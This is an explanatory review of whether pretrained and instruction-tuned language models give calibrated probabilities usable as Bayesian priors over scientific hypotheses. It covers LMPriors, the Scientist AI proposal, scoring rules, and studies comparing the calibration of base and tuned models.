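# Pretrained and instruction-tuned language models as sources of prior probabilities over hypotheses

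## What does it mean to take a prior over hypotheses from a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, so a scientific hypothesis written as a sentence also has a probability under the model. Some researchers want to use such probabilities as priors, meaning how plausible each hypothesis is before a given body of evidence comes in. But the same model exists in several versions, one for each stage of its training, and these versions assign different probabilities to the same words.

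### Why the prior matters

The job of a prior comes from Bayes' rule. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

Here P(T) is the prior, P(D | T) is the likelihood (how probable the data would be if the theory held) and P(T | D) is the posterior, the probability of the theory once the data are in. For two rival theories the constant of proportionality drops out:

P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D) = [P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂)] × [P(T₁) / P(T₂)]

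The first ratio on the right is the Bayes factor, the amount by which the evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose one researcher starts at even odds between the two theories and a second starts at 20 to 1 against T₁. If an experiment then favours T₁ by a factor of 4, the first researcher ends at 80% for T₁ and the second at about 17%. After six independent experiments of the same strength, the combined factor is 4,096 and both researchers are above 99%. The prior hardly matters once there is a lot of data, but after one experiment it determines which theory is ahead, and many open questions in science have been tested by only one or two experiments.

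Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) brought this argument to machine learning in *LMPriors*. A learning algorithm with few examples may pick up a link between commuting time and favourite colour that any person would dismiss, because the algorithm uses only the numbers and ignores the variables' names. Human experts can supply the missing judgement, but their priors are subjective, and nobody can interview them about thousands of variables. Choi and colleagues instead gave the names and short descriptions to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In one application, they tried to determine which of two variables causes the other. They used a statistical method to compute a log ratio for the two directions from the data, then added the log ratio of the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the two corresponding statements, which amounts to applying Bayes' rule in logarithms with GPT-3 supplying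 the prior.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a much more ambitious way to weigh theories stated in words. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. They call it non-agentic because, on their account, agency requires intelligence, goals and a range of available actions. The system would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

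The system has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the observations, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories, weighted by posterior probability. The averaging is meant for safety. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, ordinary training can arbitrarily settle on either one and return a confident answer. Averaging keeps the probability of harm near one half, which is what the evidence supports.

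Each theory's posterior weight is its likelihood times its prior, and the prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. In the usual notation, with L(T) for the length in bits,

P(T) ∝ 2^(−L(T))

A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability, so it must make the data about a thousand times more probable to catch up. This penalty is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Its size depends on the language used to write the theories, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. A classical result shows that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference can still outweigh the evidence in a small data set, where the prior matters most.

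A language model is attractive as a source of priors because description lengths are so hard to obtain. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a theory, and nobody has a program of any length for a claim such as "magnesium deficiency contributes to migraine". A language model returns a number for that sentence at once. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues gives language models the narrower role of generating hypotheses, which they may be good at since people write a great deal about causes and reasons. The group planned to fine-tune an existing model for this in the short term, and later to train a new system from scratch with a prior based on description length.

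### A prior from text and a prior from description length

A language model's prior is formally related to a description-length prior because any probability P corresponds to a code length of −log₂ P bits. A sentence with probability 2^(−30), for example, has a code length of 30 bits. But under a description-length prior, a theory's code length depends on how simple its mechanism is, while under a language model, a sentence's code length depends on how often people write such things in such a context. A language model therefore gives a short code to "The Earth is flat" and a long one to a simple mechanism that nobody has proposed yet, stated in unfamiliar vocabulary.

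A further difficulty is that one theory can be worded in many ways, and the model divides the theory's probability among them. Bengio and colleagues wanted their system to separate the probability of an event from the probability of the words that describe it. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI, writes in a 2026 blog post, *The Case for Scientist AI*, that current models' token probabilities measure how likely a continuation is, not how likely the claim is to be true.

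The third difference is that a description-length prior is fixed before any data arrive, whereas a language model has already learned from much of the scientific literature. Its prior is therefore a posterior given that literature. This appeals to someone like Choi, who wants the accumulated common sense. But if the training text included the experiment in D, multiplying by its likelihood counts the same evidence twice.

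LawZero's 2026 publications still use description length for the prior. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal version whose prior covers causal models and assigns each a positive probability. They intend the prior to be broad and neutral, and their example is one that favours short descriptions. They concede that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong. Their "Predictor", the component that outputs probabilities, does not start from a pretrained language model, though they say experiments that do could be an informative comparison.

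*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical 2026 LawZero paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, proposes an alternative to training on raw text called contextualization. This step rewrites most of the training data as records of who claimed what, where and when, and treats the truth of each claim as an unknown to infer. The paper explains the reason with a thought experiment. If the internet filled up with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a model trained on it would come to assert that the Earth is flat, while a system trained on contextualized records would only learn more about the people who write that sentence.

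The 2026 formal paper also argues that ordinary next-token probabilities can in principle be recovered from such a Predictor by asking for the probability of the statement that joins, with "or", all the continuations beginning with a given token. It does not explain how to go the other way, from the probabilities of words to those of theories, which is what anyone with only a language model needs to do. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and they do not test whether current training methods can produce the Predictor. For now, anyone who wants a prior over theories stated in words has to take it from an existing language model, and must choose which version to use.

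### The stages of training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The first stage, pretraining, trains the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by raising the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. A checkpoint that has only been pretrained is a base model. It tends to continue a document, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of more questions.

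Most developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of example instructions with good answers, so the model learns to reply. The next stage is preference training, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these judgements and train the language model to produce answers that score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many recent models also go through reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

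A tuned model is any checkpoint with training beyond pretraining. Experimenters often call the model they started from "base" even if it had already been tuned, so "starting checkpoint" is a safer term for it. Similarly, *LMPriors* has "pre-trained language models" in its subtitle, but Choi and colleagues used davinci-instruct-beta, a variant of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

The training stages probably produce different probabilities because their objectives differ. Pretraining and SFT penalise a model for putting too little probability on something that occurs in the text, so where the text varies, the model does better by spreading its probability. Reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring outputs, and nothing in the reward itself favours keeping probability on a second-best answer. In a related discussion of agency, Bengio and colleagues do not count a model of the distribution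 of human text as goal-directed, but they hold that instruction tuning and RLHF typically make it so.

### Getting a probability out

Even with a fixed checkpoint, assigning a prior to a hypothesis requires choosing a readout, a procedure that turns the model's output into a probability. Four readouts are common, and the migraine claim can illustrate all of them.

- String likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in "magnesium deficiency contributes to migraine" and compares the product with that of a rival sentence, as in the causal test of *LMPriors*.
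- Sampled frequency draws many answers to an open question, such as what contributes to migraine, and counts the share that name magnesium deficiency.
- P(True) presents the claim, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the next token.
- A stated percentage is the number the model writes when the prompt asks how likely the claim is.

The four can disagree for the same model and the same claim. LawZero's objection applies most directly to string likelihood, which is computed without asking the model whether the claim is true. P(True) does involve asking, but the result is still the probability of a word in a text.

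Sampling also depends on a setting called the temperature, τ. The software divides the model's raw scores by τ before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they sum to one. An 80/20 split between two tokens is unchanged at τ = 1, flattens to about 67/33 at τ = 2, and sharpens to about 94/6 at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the more likely token approaches one. Sampled frequencies therefore reflect the model's own distribution only at τ = 1.

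### Scoring the probabilities

A prior is only worth having if its numbers track the truth, and there are several ways to check. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the claims that get 70%, about 70% turn out true. Take ten answers, each given at 80%, of which six are correct. Confidence is 0.8, accuracy is 0.6, and the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a whole test by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

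ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. If the same test held ten more answers at 60%, again with six correct, that group's gap would be zero and the ECE of the test would be 0.1. The figure depends somewhat on how one draws the groups.

The Brier score is the mean over all answers of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The ten answers at 80%, six of them correct, score (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Stating 60% for all ten would have scored 0.24, the lowest score any single probability could get. In general, if a claim is true with probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. A scoring rule is called proper if, like this one, it gives forecasters the best expected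 score when they report the probability they actually hold. The log score, −log of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It penalises confident errors much more heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Absolute error, |p − y|, is improper because someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely minimises the expected error by reporting 100%.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. The table compares three hypothetical forecasters on 100 hypotheses, 30 of which are true. The last column gives AUROC, a measure of discrimination, which is the ability to give true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half.

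| Forecaster | Probabilities given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 30% to all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Two groups | 60% to 40 hypotheses (24 true), 10% to 60 (6 true) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Right order, wrong scale | 10% to the 30 true ones, 5% to the 70 false ones | 0.305 | 0.245 | 1.00 |

The first forecaster, which gives every hypothesis a probability of 30%, is perfectly calibrated but useless as a prior. It sets the prior odds between any two hypotheses at 1, so the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor. The third separates true hypotheses from false ones perfectly, yet has a worse Brier score than the first, because its probabilities for the true hypotheses are far too low, only about twice those for the false ones. With a record of past outcomes, one can correct this by rescaling the probabilities, much as a change of temperature does. On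 a true-or-false question, changing the temperature moves every probability towards or away from 50% and keeps their order the same. Rescaling can't help the first forecaster, because it gives every hypothesis the same probability.

Both properties depend on the set of questions as well as the model, so good calibration on trivia is only weak evidence of good calibration on unproven theories. Probabilities for rival theories must also meet requirements that none of these scores test. For example, the probabilities of mutually exclusive theories must not add up to more than one.

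## Why would a model trained only to predict text give calibrated probabilities?

Pretraining grades a model by the log score, averaged over the tokens of the training text. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out, this average, also called the cross-entropy loss, splits into a constant and a distance:

average loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

Here P is the distribution of the text and Q is the distribution the model assigns. The entropy of the text, H(P), is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q is from P and equals zero only when the two match. If half the documents that begin in a certain way continue with "increases" and half with "decreases", the loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability of 50%.

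A model at the minimum of its training loss would therefore be perfectly calibrated to its training text. No real model reaches that minimum. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. An explanation of calibration therefore has to work for a model that still has a great deal to learn.

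### The improvement a miscalibrated model leaves unused

Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite answer to each of a thousand trivia questions, and the favourite is right on only 600 of them. Now lower the favourite to 60% everywhere and scale up all the other answers by a third, so that they share 40% instead of 30%. On the 600 questions where the favourite was right, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), about 0.154. On the other 400, the correct answer has gained a third in probability, so the loss falls by ln(4/3), about 0.288. The average change is

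0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023

The model lowers its loss just by becoming less confident, without learning any new facts. Halving the error, to 65% confidence with 60% accuracy, cuts this reduction to a quarter, or about 0.005. The loss therefore penalizes gross miscalibration heavily but mild miscalibration only weakly.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for yes-or-no predictions. Under a strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probability minimises, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for replacing its outputs with other outputs lowers its average loss. For example, if claims given 70% come true 60% of the time, replacing every 70% with 60% lowers the loss, whereas no replacement would help if they came true 70% of the time. This condition, called local optimality,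 is much weaker than reaching the global minimum. Even a forecaster who gives every hypothesis the base rate meets it, so a model can be calibrated while barely distinguishing likely hypotheses from unlikely ones.

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee local optimality, because a model may be unable to express the correction. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, which can only fit an S-shaped curve of a fixed form. In their example, two classes have equally many points, one spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. Where the classes overlap, the true probability is 50% throughout, but the best-fitting curve rises from below 50% to above it. Always answering 50% would be calibrated but would have a higher loss. A large neural network is more flexible, because a few extra layers can compute most simple corrections. Błasiok and colleagues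 therefore expect a well-trained network to have made these corrections already, though they offer this as a heuristic, not a theorem about real training runs.

Calibration depends on the loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers trained on small data sets until they fit the training labels almost perfectly. At that point, a lower training loss no longer meant a lower loss on new images, and many classifiers became badly overconfident. Language models learn from enormous data sets, often in a single pass, and their developers monitor the loss on held-out text, so the training loss stays close to the loss on new text.

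Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They compare the total probability a model gives to all texts it rates above some threshold probability with those texts' share of the training distribution. The gap equals the slope of the loss when one scales all those probabilities up or down together. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so the gap is too. Since this checks only one threshold, it is a weaker property than a low ECE.

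### Grouping strings by meaning

Calibrated next-token probabilities are enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, but hypotheses rarely come in that form. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so its probability for the answer is spread over all of these. The pretraining loss scores only token predictions, so it isn't obvious that the total probability over all the wordings should be calibrated too.

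Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, asked when it is. They start from a collapsing function B, which assigns every possible answer string z to a class k. With "semantic" collapsing, all the strings that give the same answer go into one class. For a question x, the model's probability for a class is the sum over its strings:

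C(k | x) = Σ Q(z | x), over all z with B(z) = k

Answers with the same meaning are grouped into one class. The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class, and the model counts as accurate if that class contains the reference answer. In practice, this confidence can be estimated by sampling the model's answer many times and taking the fraction of samples that fall in the most common class.

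Their main theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated over such classes exactly when a certain family of corrections can't lower its loss. Each correction multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by a weight w, which depends only on the confidence, and then rescales so that everything sums to one. Among questions with the same confidence, the slope of the average loss with respect to log w, measured at w = 1, works out as

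slope = confidence − accuracy

For the model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the slope is 0.1, so lowering w reduces the loss. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero. The loss is convex in log w (its graph is bowl-shaped), so when the slope is zero, no correction of any size would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that if these corrections could barely reduce a model's loss, the model must be nearly calibrated.

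The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping strings, even grouping answers by their first letter. It establishes that calibration and local optimality are equivalent, but not whether a trained model has either.

### Which corrections does pretraining find?

Nakkiran and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and co-authors partly supports this. It shows that the best network of a given size already includes any correction that a somewhat smaller network could compute, but training is not guaranteed to find the best network. The assumption is still fairly modest, since a model can satisfy it while being far from the best possible predictor.

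It remains to say which corrections are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer it has to start adjusting with the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues derived the exact adjustment. The new probability of each possible next token is proportional to

old probability × [1 + (w − 1) × g]

where g is the chance that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes that token. To bring 70% down to 60%, w must be 9/14, or about 0.64. Take a model that is 70% sure of Paris. The opening token "Paris" has g = 1, and after rescaling it keeps 86% of its old probability. "Rome" has g = 0 and gains a third. "The" leaves the answer open at g = 0.7, so its probability doesn't change, and the correction comes later, when the sentence reaches the name of the city.

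The only other thing the correction needs is g. If a model can already compute how likely it is to end up at its most likely answer, the correction requires only a small addition to the network. The proof again falls slightly short of what the argument needs, because it shows that the correction is simple to represent, but not that training will learn it.

From this, Nakkiran and colleagues derive a testable condition. A base model should be calibrated over classes of meaning when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token, even if it can't identify the correct answer. The formula requires g at every token, but they test only the start of the answer, where prediction is probably hardest.

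The theory covers only the top class. This matters a good deal for anyone who wants a prior, because Bayes' rule works with the odds between hypotheses. If a model divides its probability 60/30/10 among three hypotheses, there is some reason to trust the 60% but none to trust the three-to-one odds between the other two. Calibrating the entire distribution would require a much larger family of corrections, which, according to the paper, is too large for a model to learn from samples.

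A model could be overconfident in chemistry and underconfident in physics and still be calibrated on the two together. To be calibrated in each, it has to recognise which kind of question it faces, which was easy with the four very different data sets in the study. But training presumably puts little pressure on a model to learn a correction that applies only to a rare kind of question, because the correction reduces the total loss very little. Questions about unproven theories in a small field are rare in this way in any large collection of text.

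### The tests

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families (the main text has "Gemini", but the model list has Gemma). The questions came from GSM8K (school-level word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Five worked examples preceded each question. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, for up to 10,000 questions per data set, and grouped the answers by meaning. For mathematics, they extracted and compared the final answers. For most other questions, they had another language model judge whether two answers agreed.

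The prompts asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, in mathematics only, a chain of reasoning followed by the answer. There were more than 650 evaluations in total, each scored with a smoothed version of the ECE.

Almost all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. On the competition problems, for example, the base version of Qwen3-14B had calibration errors of 0.030 for phrases and 0.024 for sentences. Size made little difference to calibration, although earlier multiple-choice studies had found that larger models were better calibrated. Models with under a billion parameters got far more questions wrong, but they were correspondingly less confident. The similar results for phrases and sentences are good evidence for the theory. A sentence can be worded in many more ways than a phrase, and there is no reason to expect a model calibrated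 only on tokens to give the right total probability to all the wordings of an answer.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reasoning training, since these do not minimise a log loss, but it doesn't rule it out. In the tests, many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. On the competition problems, the tuned Qwen3-14B had an error of about 0.50 when answering in sentences and 0.95 when answering in one word. An error of 0.95 is possible only if nearly every answer was both confident and marked wrong. Ordinary overconfidence seems unlikely to explain so large an error, and some of it may come from how the model formatted its answers. Nakkiran and colleagues excluded overlong responses, and mention that Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for a single word.

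Nakkiran and colleagues made a more informative comparison by testing Mistral-7B-v0.1 as a base model, after SFT, and after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the SFT version stayed much closer to the base model. This fits the theory well, because SFT keeps the log loss and DPO replaces it, but the comparison covers only one lineage of one size. In the 2025 version of their abstract, they attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning". In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral result supports a narrower claim than the new wording, since SFT is also instruction tuning. The old wording doesn't fit exactly either, because DPO is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

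*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 had lower entropy than their base models, meaning that they spread their probability over fewer continuations. Tuning had also raised their log loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises.

#### Chain of thought

Reasoning before answering made base models poorly calibrated too. On the competition problems, the calibration error of the base Qwen3-14B rose to about 0.20. The theory predicts poor calibration here, because a model that has to work through a hard problem can't predict its final answer before doing the work. But it doesn't predict the direction of the error, which for the base models was underconfidence. This can happen when, for example, 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the correct answer and the other 20 reach different wrong ones. The most common answer is then right,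 but the model's confidence in it, measured by its share of the chains, is only 60%. If this happens on question after question, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is around 60%. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on the school-level problems and overconfident on the competition ones.

Reasoning therefore improves the model's answer but makes the sampled frequency a worse estimate of probability. Someone who wants a prior from a base model has to choose whether to let it reason, which is awkward because the hypotheses most worth assessing often take some thought.

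#### Testing the condition directly

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether calibration depends on a model predicting its own answers. They trained LoRA adapters, which add a small set of trainable weights to a model whose own weights stay fixed, for five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter learned to output the original model's final answers immediately after the question, including answers the model would normally reach only after a chain of reasoning. The training did not use the correct answers.

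Testing each model with three answer styles gave 15 cases, all on GSM8K. The model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter predicted its answers well. The poor predictions and the large calibration errors came from the chain-of-thought cases and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This experiment bears more directly on the proposed mechanism than the others do, but 15 cases from one model family and one data set aren't enough to confirm the mechanism or rule it out.

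Calibration may also worsen as text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports that the entropy of base models' generated text rises with length, while their log loss on human writing stays flat or falls slightly. In a calibrated model, the two would stay close. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, notes that the results from Nakkiran and colleagues cover only short answers and leave multi-step scientific reasoning an open question. A one-line hypothesis is within the range of lengths they tested, but a page-long theory is not.

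### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

In the theorem, an answer is accurate if it matches the reference answer, which is whatever text follows the question in the data. The guarantee is therefore about what text comes next. On TriviaQA it is also about truth, because the people who compiled the reference answers took care to get them right. The mathematics sets are similar.

Nakkiran and colleagues would expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The reference answers are true but differ from what much of the training text would lead a model to expect, so a base model can fit that text well and still be miscalibrated on the test. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that training collections contain many factual errors, which base models may reproduce.

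*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) first argued that a calibrated model would produce falsehoods even if its training data contained no errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays, which a model can only memorise because no pattern links a name to a date. They prove that, for facts of this type, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. These errors matter less when the model is used as a source of priors. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, a sampled answer will almost always be wrong, and treating it as an assertion causes trouble, but the distribution itself is exactly right as a statement of ignorance.

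Unsettled theories are a harder case because they have no reference answer. Until the 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was involved in most cases. If a base model were trained only on text from before 1980, and 95% of the passages on the cause of ulcers named stress or acid, the model should give those answers a probability of 95%. It would then be calibrated in the theorem's sense, and any shift towards bacteria would raise its loss.

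That 95% is also a good prior if claims with that much support in the literature turn out to be true 95% of the time. If only 70% of them are true, the figure is far too high, and minimizing the pretraining loss won't correct it, because lowering the figure would make the model worse at predicting what doctors write.

Training text also records the outcomes of many past disputes, so a model could learn how often a confident consensus survives. A prompt formatted as an answer key written decades later might draw on that knowledge. This possibility is the best argument for using a base model on open questions, but it assumes that unsettled theories resemble settled ones, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Settled questions tend to be those that were practical to test, and open ones may be harder to test. Calibration is a property of averages over a set of questions, and nobody can yet compute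 the average for theories whose truth is unknown.

A probability in a model's output can also refer to different things. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes between a distribution over completions, which reflects how texts continue, a distribution over responses, which reflects what a model should answer, and a distribution over events in the world. Suppose a theory has a 70% chance of being true. An ideal event distribution gives it 70%. A system that should always give its best guess answers "true" every time, so its response probability is 100%. The completion probability could be almost anything, depending on who writes about the theory and where. Pretraining fits only the completion distribution. The completion and event probabilities roughly coincide for a trivia question with a well-compiled answer key, but they don't in general.

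A language model's probabilities can differ from the actual chances even when the text states the odds. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave language models passages about coins, dice and similar situations in which the chances followed from the numbers in the passage. The models' probabilities for the possible outcomes did not match those chances, and they shifted with the choice of words, their order and how common they were. Scientific hypotheses rarely come with stated odds, so similar distortions would be much harder to notice in the probabilities a model gives them.

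The contextualization step planned for the Scientist AI is meant to address this problem. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio reserved the label "verified fact" for things like proven theorems and treated even the claims in scientific papers as things people have said. Existing base models learned from text without such labels, so the probability they give for an unsettled theory mixes how well supported it is with how often people assert it.

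## How much worse is calibration after instruction tuning and preference training?

Most comparisons of base and tuned models use multiple-choice questions. The prompt labels each option with a letter, and researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. This way, they don't have to add up the probabilities of many wordings of one answer, and they can run the same test on both checkpoints. The usual choice is MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. Nearly all the results show that tuned models are overconfident, but the results differ on which stage of training is responsible.

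### Early measurements

Developers have since replaced the models measured from 2022 to 2024, but those measurements established the method, and later work still relies on them.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on MMLU, BIG-Bench and logic questions when the answer options were lettered. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was good even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where Nakkiran and colleagues would expect a base model to be miscalibrated. This may be because lettered options look like an exam, and most exam answer keys in the training text are right. If so, the result gives some support for putting open questions to a base model in the form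 of an answer key.

Two other results from Kadavath and colleagues are less encouraging for anyone who wants a prior. First, when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy dropped and the probabilities for that option became badly calibrated. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. A scientist with three candidate theories also needs a probability that all three are wrong, and a base model will probably set it too low. Second, when the model judged its own answers with no examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, not the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

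Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic also ran a quick experiment on RLHF versions of the same models. These looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three evaluations. At that temperature, a 95/5 split between two options becomes about 76/24, and 99/1 becomes about 86/14. If one temperature worked everywhere, RLHF would only have sharpened the base model's distribution, and raising the temperature would recover the original probabilities. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could undo.

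The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training (all training that follows pretraining). The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the tuned one. The tuned model had not lost knowledge, since both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. On TruthfulQA, the tuned model was much more accurate than the base model, although OpenAI had not checked whether the tuning data contained questions from that test.

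GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 suggests that its top answers were overconfident by roughly 15 percentage points, because the caption describes grouping the probabilities of all four options, not only the top choice. If a model puts g too much probability on its top choice, it puts g too little on the other three combined, so the average gap per option is about (g + g)/4, or g/2. The plots cover part of one test with one readout, and they can't show whether SFT or RLHF caused the change because OpenAI published almost nothing about the training.

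### Why base models need examples

In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to two families of tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. The seven test tasks included MMLU, logic questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. In larger models, the difference in accuracy between base and tuned versions shrank or even reversed, but the difference in calibration remained.

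The base models were well calibrated only under certain conditions. With five worked examples in the prompt, their confidence matched their accuracy quite closely. Without examples, they were often underconfident, and on some tasks a tuned model then had the lower ECE. The reason is that a base model may continue a question in many ways, and starting with the letter of an option is only one of them. He and colleagues express this by splitting the probability of an answer into two factors:

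P(answer | question) = P(answer | question, format) × P(format | question)

Suppose a model gives the four answer letters a combined probability of 40% as its next token, and B gets 70% of that. The probability of B is then 28%. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the model looks underconfident by 42 points, although its choice between the options is perfectly calibrated. Worked examples in the prompt show the model that a letter comes next, which brings the combined probability of the four letters close to 100%.

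The underconfidence is therefore partly due to how the probabilities were measured. He and colleagues measured each letter's probability over the whole vocabulary. In the example, dividing that probability by the combined probability of the four letters would have given 70% without any worked examples. They got a similar effect by marking the options "(A)" instead of "A", which shifted much of the uncertainty about format from the letter to the bracket. This narrowed the gap between prompts with and without worked examples but did not close it. Anyone reading a prior from a base model should normalise in a similar way, since a low raw probability may only mean that the model was likely to write something else.

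Worked examples changed how often the tuned models began their answers with a letter but had little effect on their overconfidence.

### One temperature or many?

He and colleagues also checked whether a single temperature could repair a tuned model. For each task, they took five questions and found the temperature that brought the probabilities of Llama-2-Chat 70B closest to those of its base model. This way, they learned how much tuning had sharpened the distribution without having to estimate accuracy from five answers. The temperatures ranged from 1.25 on elementary science questions to 3.62 on recognising toxic comments, with 2.27 for MMLU. The effects also varied from subject to subject within MMLU, as these six examples show:

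| MMLU subject | ECE of Llama-2-Chat 70B | ECE at temperature 2.5 | ECE at a temperature matched to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.349 | 0.126 | 0.166 |
| Professional law | 0.313 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| College physics | 0.292 | 0.118 | 0.157 |
| College biology | 0.127 | 0.116 | 0.074 |
| Jurisprudence | 0.072 | 0.235 | 0.150 |
| High school government and politics | 0.051 | 0.146 | 0.066 |

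A temperature of 2.5 improves calibration where the chat model is very overconfident and worsens it where the model's high confidence was mostly justified. Some subjects have only about 100 questions, so individual entries are noisy, but the fixed temperature raised ECE in all 11 subjects where the chat model's ECE was below 0.10. Tuning evidently did more than sharpen every distribution by the same amount. This is a serious problem for priors over open questions, because a new field has no answer key for learning the right correction. Matching the chat model to its base model requires no answer key, but the correction then comes from the base model, whose probabilities one could use directly.

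### Counting every option

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found less consistent results when they compared seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families on common-sense, science and medical questions as well as MMLU. The ECE fell after tuning in several cases, including OLMo-7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a passage. None of the prompts included worked examples, which may explain some of these cases, given how the Llama base models had behaved without such examples.

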